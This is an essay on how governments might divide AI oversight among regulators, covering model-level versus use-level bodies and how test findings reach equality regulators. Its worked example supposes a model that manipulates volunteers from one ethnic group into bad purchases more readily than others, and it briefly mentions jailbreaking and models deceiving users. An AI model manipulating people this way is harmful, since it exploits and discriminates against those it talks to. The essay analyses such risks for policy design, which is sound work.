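One option is to make a single regulator responsible for all AI risks. Taylor Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, told Canada's parliament that an earlier bill would have created one body to regulate a wide variety of AI, much as he understood the EU's AI Act to do (openparliament.ca). The advantage is that institutions would not have to pass findings to one another. The main objections are that a single regulator would need to understand everything from hospitals to job advertisements, and that it would tend to neglect whichever mission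 its overseers notice least.

Owen expects Canada and many other countries to divide responsibility for AI risks among different bodies. He would leave most consumer uses of AI to an online-harms regulator, which could make companies assess risks and publish information, as Canada has considered for social media. Existing authorities would handle risks to health care and the financial system, and emergencies would need a different approach. He thinks these risks are too different to treat the same way.

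Dividing oversight among separate bodies draws on people who already know each harm, but when one model causes several harms, no single body sees the whole fault.

A government could instead divide the work by stage of production. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oliver Ritchie proposes a new British regulator for the companies that build the most powerful models, alongside the existing regulators of banks, broadcasters and other users. He compares this to road safety, where some rules apply to the design of cars, such as those on seat belts, and others to how people drive. A government that wants a model to resist "jailbreaking" (tricks that get round its safeguards) could then ask a few developers once, instead of asking thousands of businesses that cannot change the model.

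Ritchie's examples are mostly severe misuse, loss of control and sexual conversations with children, but the same division would suit bias. The developer can retrain a model, and the employer can check how a hiring tool treats its applicants. A model-level body could tell the equality regulator which version of a model it had tested, how it had tested it, and how large a difference it had found between groups. If applicants complained about hiring tools from three companies, and all three tools used the same model, the equality regulator could ask the model-level body to look for a common cause.

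In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise both rules on models and rules on uses. A business that uses a model can rarely detect dangers that arose during training, and may itself be the victim if the model deceives its users. Rules on uses can also apply very broadly. They argue that under a 2025 Texas bill, an employer who merely advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

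Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on AI models single out the wrong thing. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, was better at mathematics and programming than many larger models, but was almost certainly too small for California's vetoed SB 1047 to cover. Two models can also be dangerous only in combination, and some risks, such as the theft of a secret technique, aren't properties of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers as companies. They give the example of a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on the relevant research and development.

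These criticisms improve the division by stage more than they refute it. The upstream body could supervise developers instead of individual models, while other regulators still dealt with uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses may be necessary, and they leave aside single-task software, such as programs that process insurance claims, which causes many present harms. But their spending test would miss a small company whose freely available model is as persuasive as a frontier one, and the UN's scientific panel found that developers can build such models.

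### Should the tester share what it finds?

A division by stage works only if the people who test models can pass on what they learn, and two British proposals disagree about this. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a Tony Blair Institute paper by researchers from several institutions, proposes making the AI Safety Institute (AISI) independent of ministers, with a mandate to share relevant information with other regulators and the public. The law would define the purposes of this sharing and protect trade secrets. AISI would not become a regulator, because companies might trust it less if it did.

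Ritchie also wants to keep AISI separate from the new regulator and strictly limit the information they share. He takes seriously the worry that companies will tell AISI less if a regulator can use the information against them. He argues that Britain has dealt with similar problems in finance, and that companies already trust AISI not to give their confidential information to Ofcom or the competition regulator.

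The first plan makes it easier for a finding of bias to reach the equality regulator, while the second makes it more likely that AISI will get the access it needs to find anything. The Tony Blair Institute's paper does not fully avoid Ritchie's problem, because it would let ministers penalise companies based on AISI's evidence until a permanent arrangement was ready. A company facing a penalty may not care much whether AISI counts as a regulator. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

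AISI currently depends on companies' cooperation, so its caution makes sense. The trade-off would be less severe if the law required companies to provide access, because a company could no longer refuse to share a model when it disliked where the results might go. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham has called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If a company can do that to outside experts, they need a right to report their findings as well as a place in its offices.

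A narrower kind of sharing might satisfy both sides. The tester could pass on the size of a difference between groups and how it was measured, but not the company's code or training techniques. The company might get a few weeks to respond first. The equality regulator could then use the finding to justify demanding its own test, rather than as evidence in court. The American agreement on energy trading data shows that two agencies can write down in advance who may see sensitive information.

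### A model that manipulates one ethnic group more readily

Suppose testers ask a new model to talk 1,000 volunteers into a purchase that is plainly bad for them. It persuades 20% of the 100 volunteers from one ethnic group and 10% of the other 900. If the model were equally likely to persuade members of either group, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than 1% of such tests. The model may be inferring people's ethnicity from their names or writing style.

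The finding might never reach a regulator. If the testers allow a success rate of up to 15% and look only at the average, the model passes, because it succeeds 11% of the time across all 1,000 volunteers. They might also have recruited too few people from the group. With 4 successes among 20 volunteers, the rate would still be 20%, but it could easily be due to luck.

Suppose the testers do compare the groups, and they work for a single AI regulator. They can tell the fairness team directly, and the regulator can order the developer to correct the model. The finding is most likely to be lost when managers decide what to do next. They may set it aside because the 11% average is below the limit, a hacking incident is in the newspapers, and the fairness team has six people. If a minister has told the regulator not to act on bias, the finding may go no further, because no other body is responsible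 for dealing with it.

If governments divide the work by type of harm, one body deals with manipulation and another with discrimination. The manipulation body runs the test, sees an acceptable average and leaves the difference between groups to the equality regulator. The equality regulator has no access to unreleased models, so it can't discover the problem itself before release. Complaints won't help much afterwards, because victims can't compare their conversations with other people's. The equality regulator therefore won't learn of the finding unless the manipulation body has a duty to pass it on.

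When a model-level body works alongside use-level regulators, its testers can press the developer to retrain the model and also warn the equality regulator. They should tell the financial regulator too, since a bank may be about to use the model to sell loans. With more people to tell, the finding can get lost in more places. Confidentiality rules may stop the testers from telling anyone. The equality regulator may not know which products use the model, or may have nobody who can interpret the test. The Tony Blair Institute's paper compared £10 million in government funding to build existing regulators' AI capabilities with a planned £400 million for AISI by the end of the decade.

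Britain already has several parts of this third arrangement. AISI's remit includes manipulation, but it doesn't have to pursue the difference between ethnic groups. Its staff could tell the equality regulator about the difference, but they would have no duty to do so. In the EU, the AI Office can demand information about manipulation, but the difference would reach an equality regulator only indirectly, through a national authority.

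A rough calculation shows how much a duty to pass on findings could matter. Suppose a finding has to survive four steps: testers compare the groups, they recognise the difference as important, they tell the right regulator, and the regulator acts. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the finding survives all four with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If nobody has a duty to tell the regulator and the chance that someone does is only 10%, the probability that all four steps happen falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 5%. Making the other three steps certain would raise it only to 10%, while a duty that raised the chance of telling the regulator to 80% would raise it to 41%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why money spent on better tests will achieve little if the regulator never receives the results.

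A duty to pass on findings could also discourage companies from looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only once a company discovers that its model is dangerous, the company has a reason not to investigate. Similarly, a developer that must report any difference between ethnic groups might stop recording its volunteers' ethnicity. The law would therefore have to require developers to compare the groups as well as report any difference. It would also have to require a new comparison whenever the developer substantially changes the model. Otherwise, the equality regulator could spend a year investigating a version that nobody uses any more.
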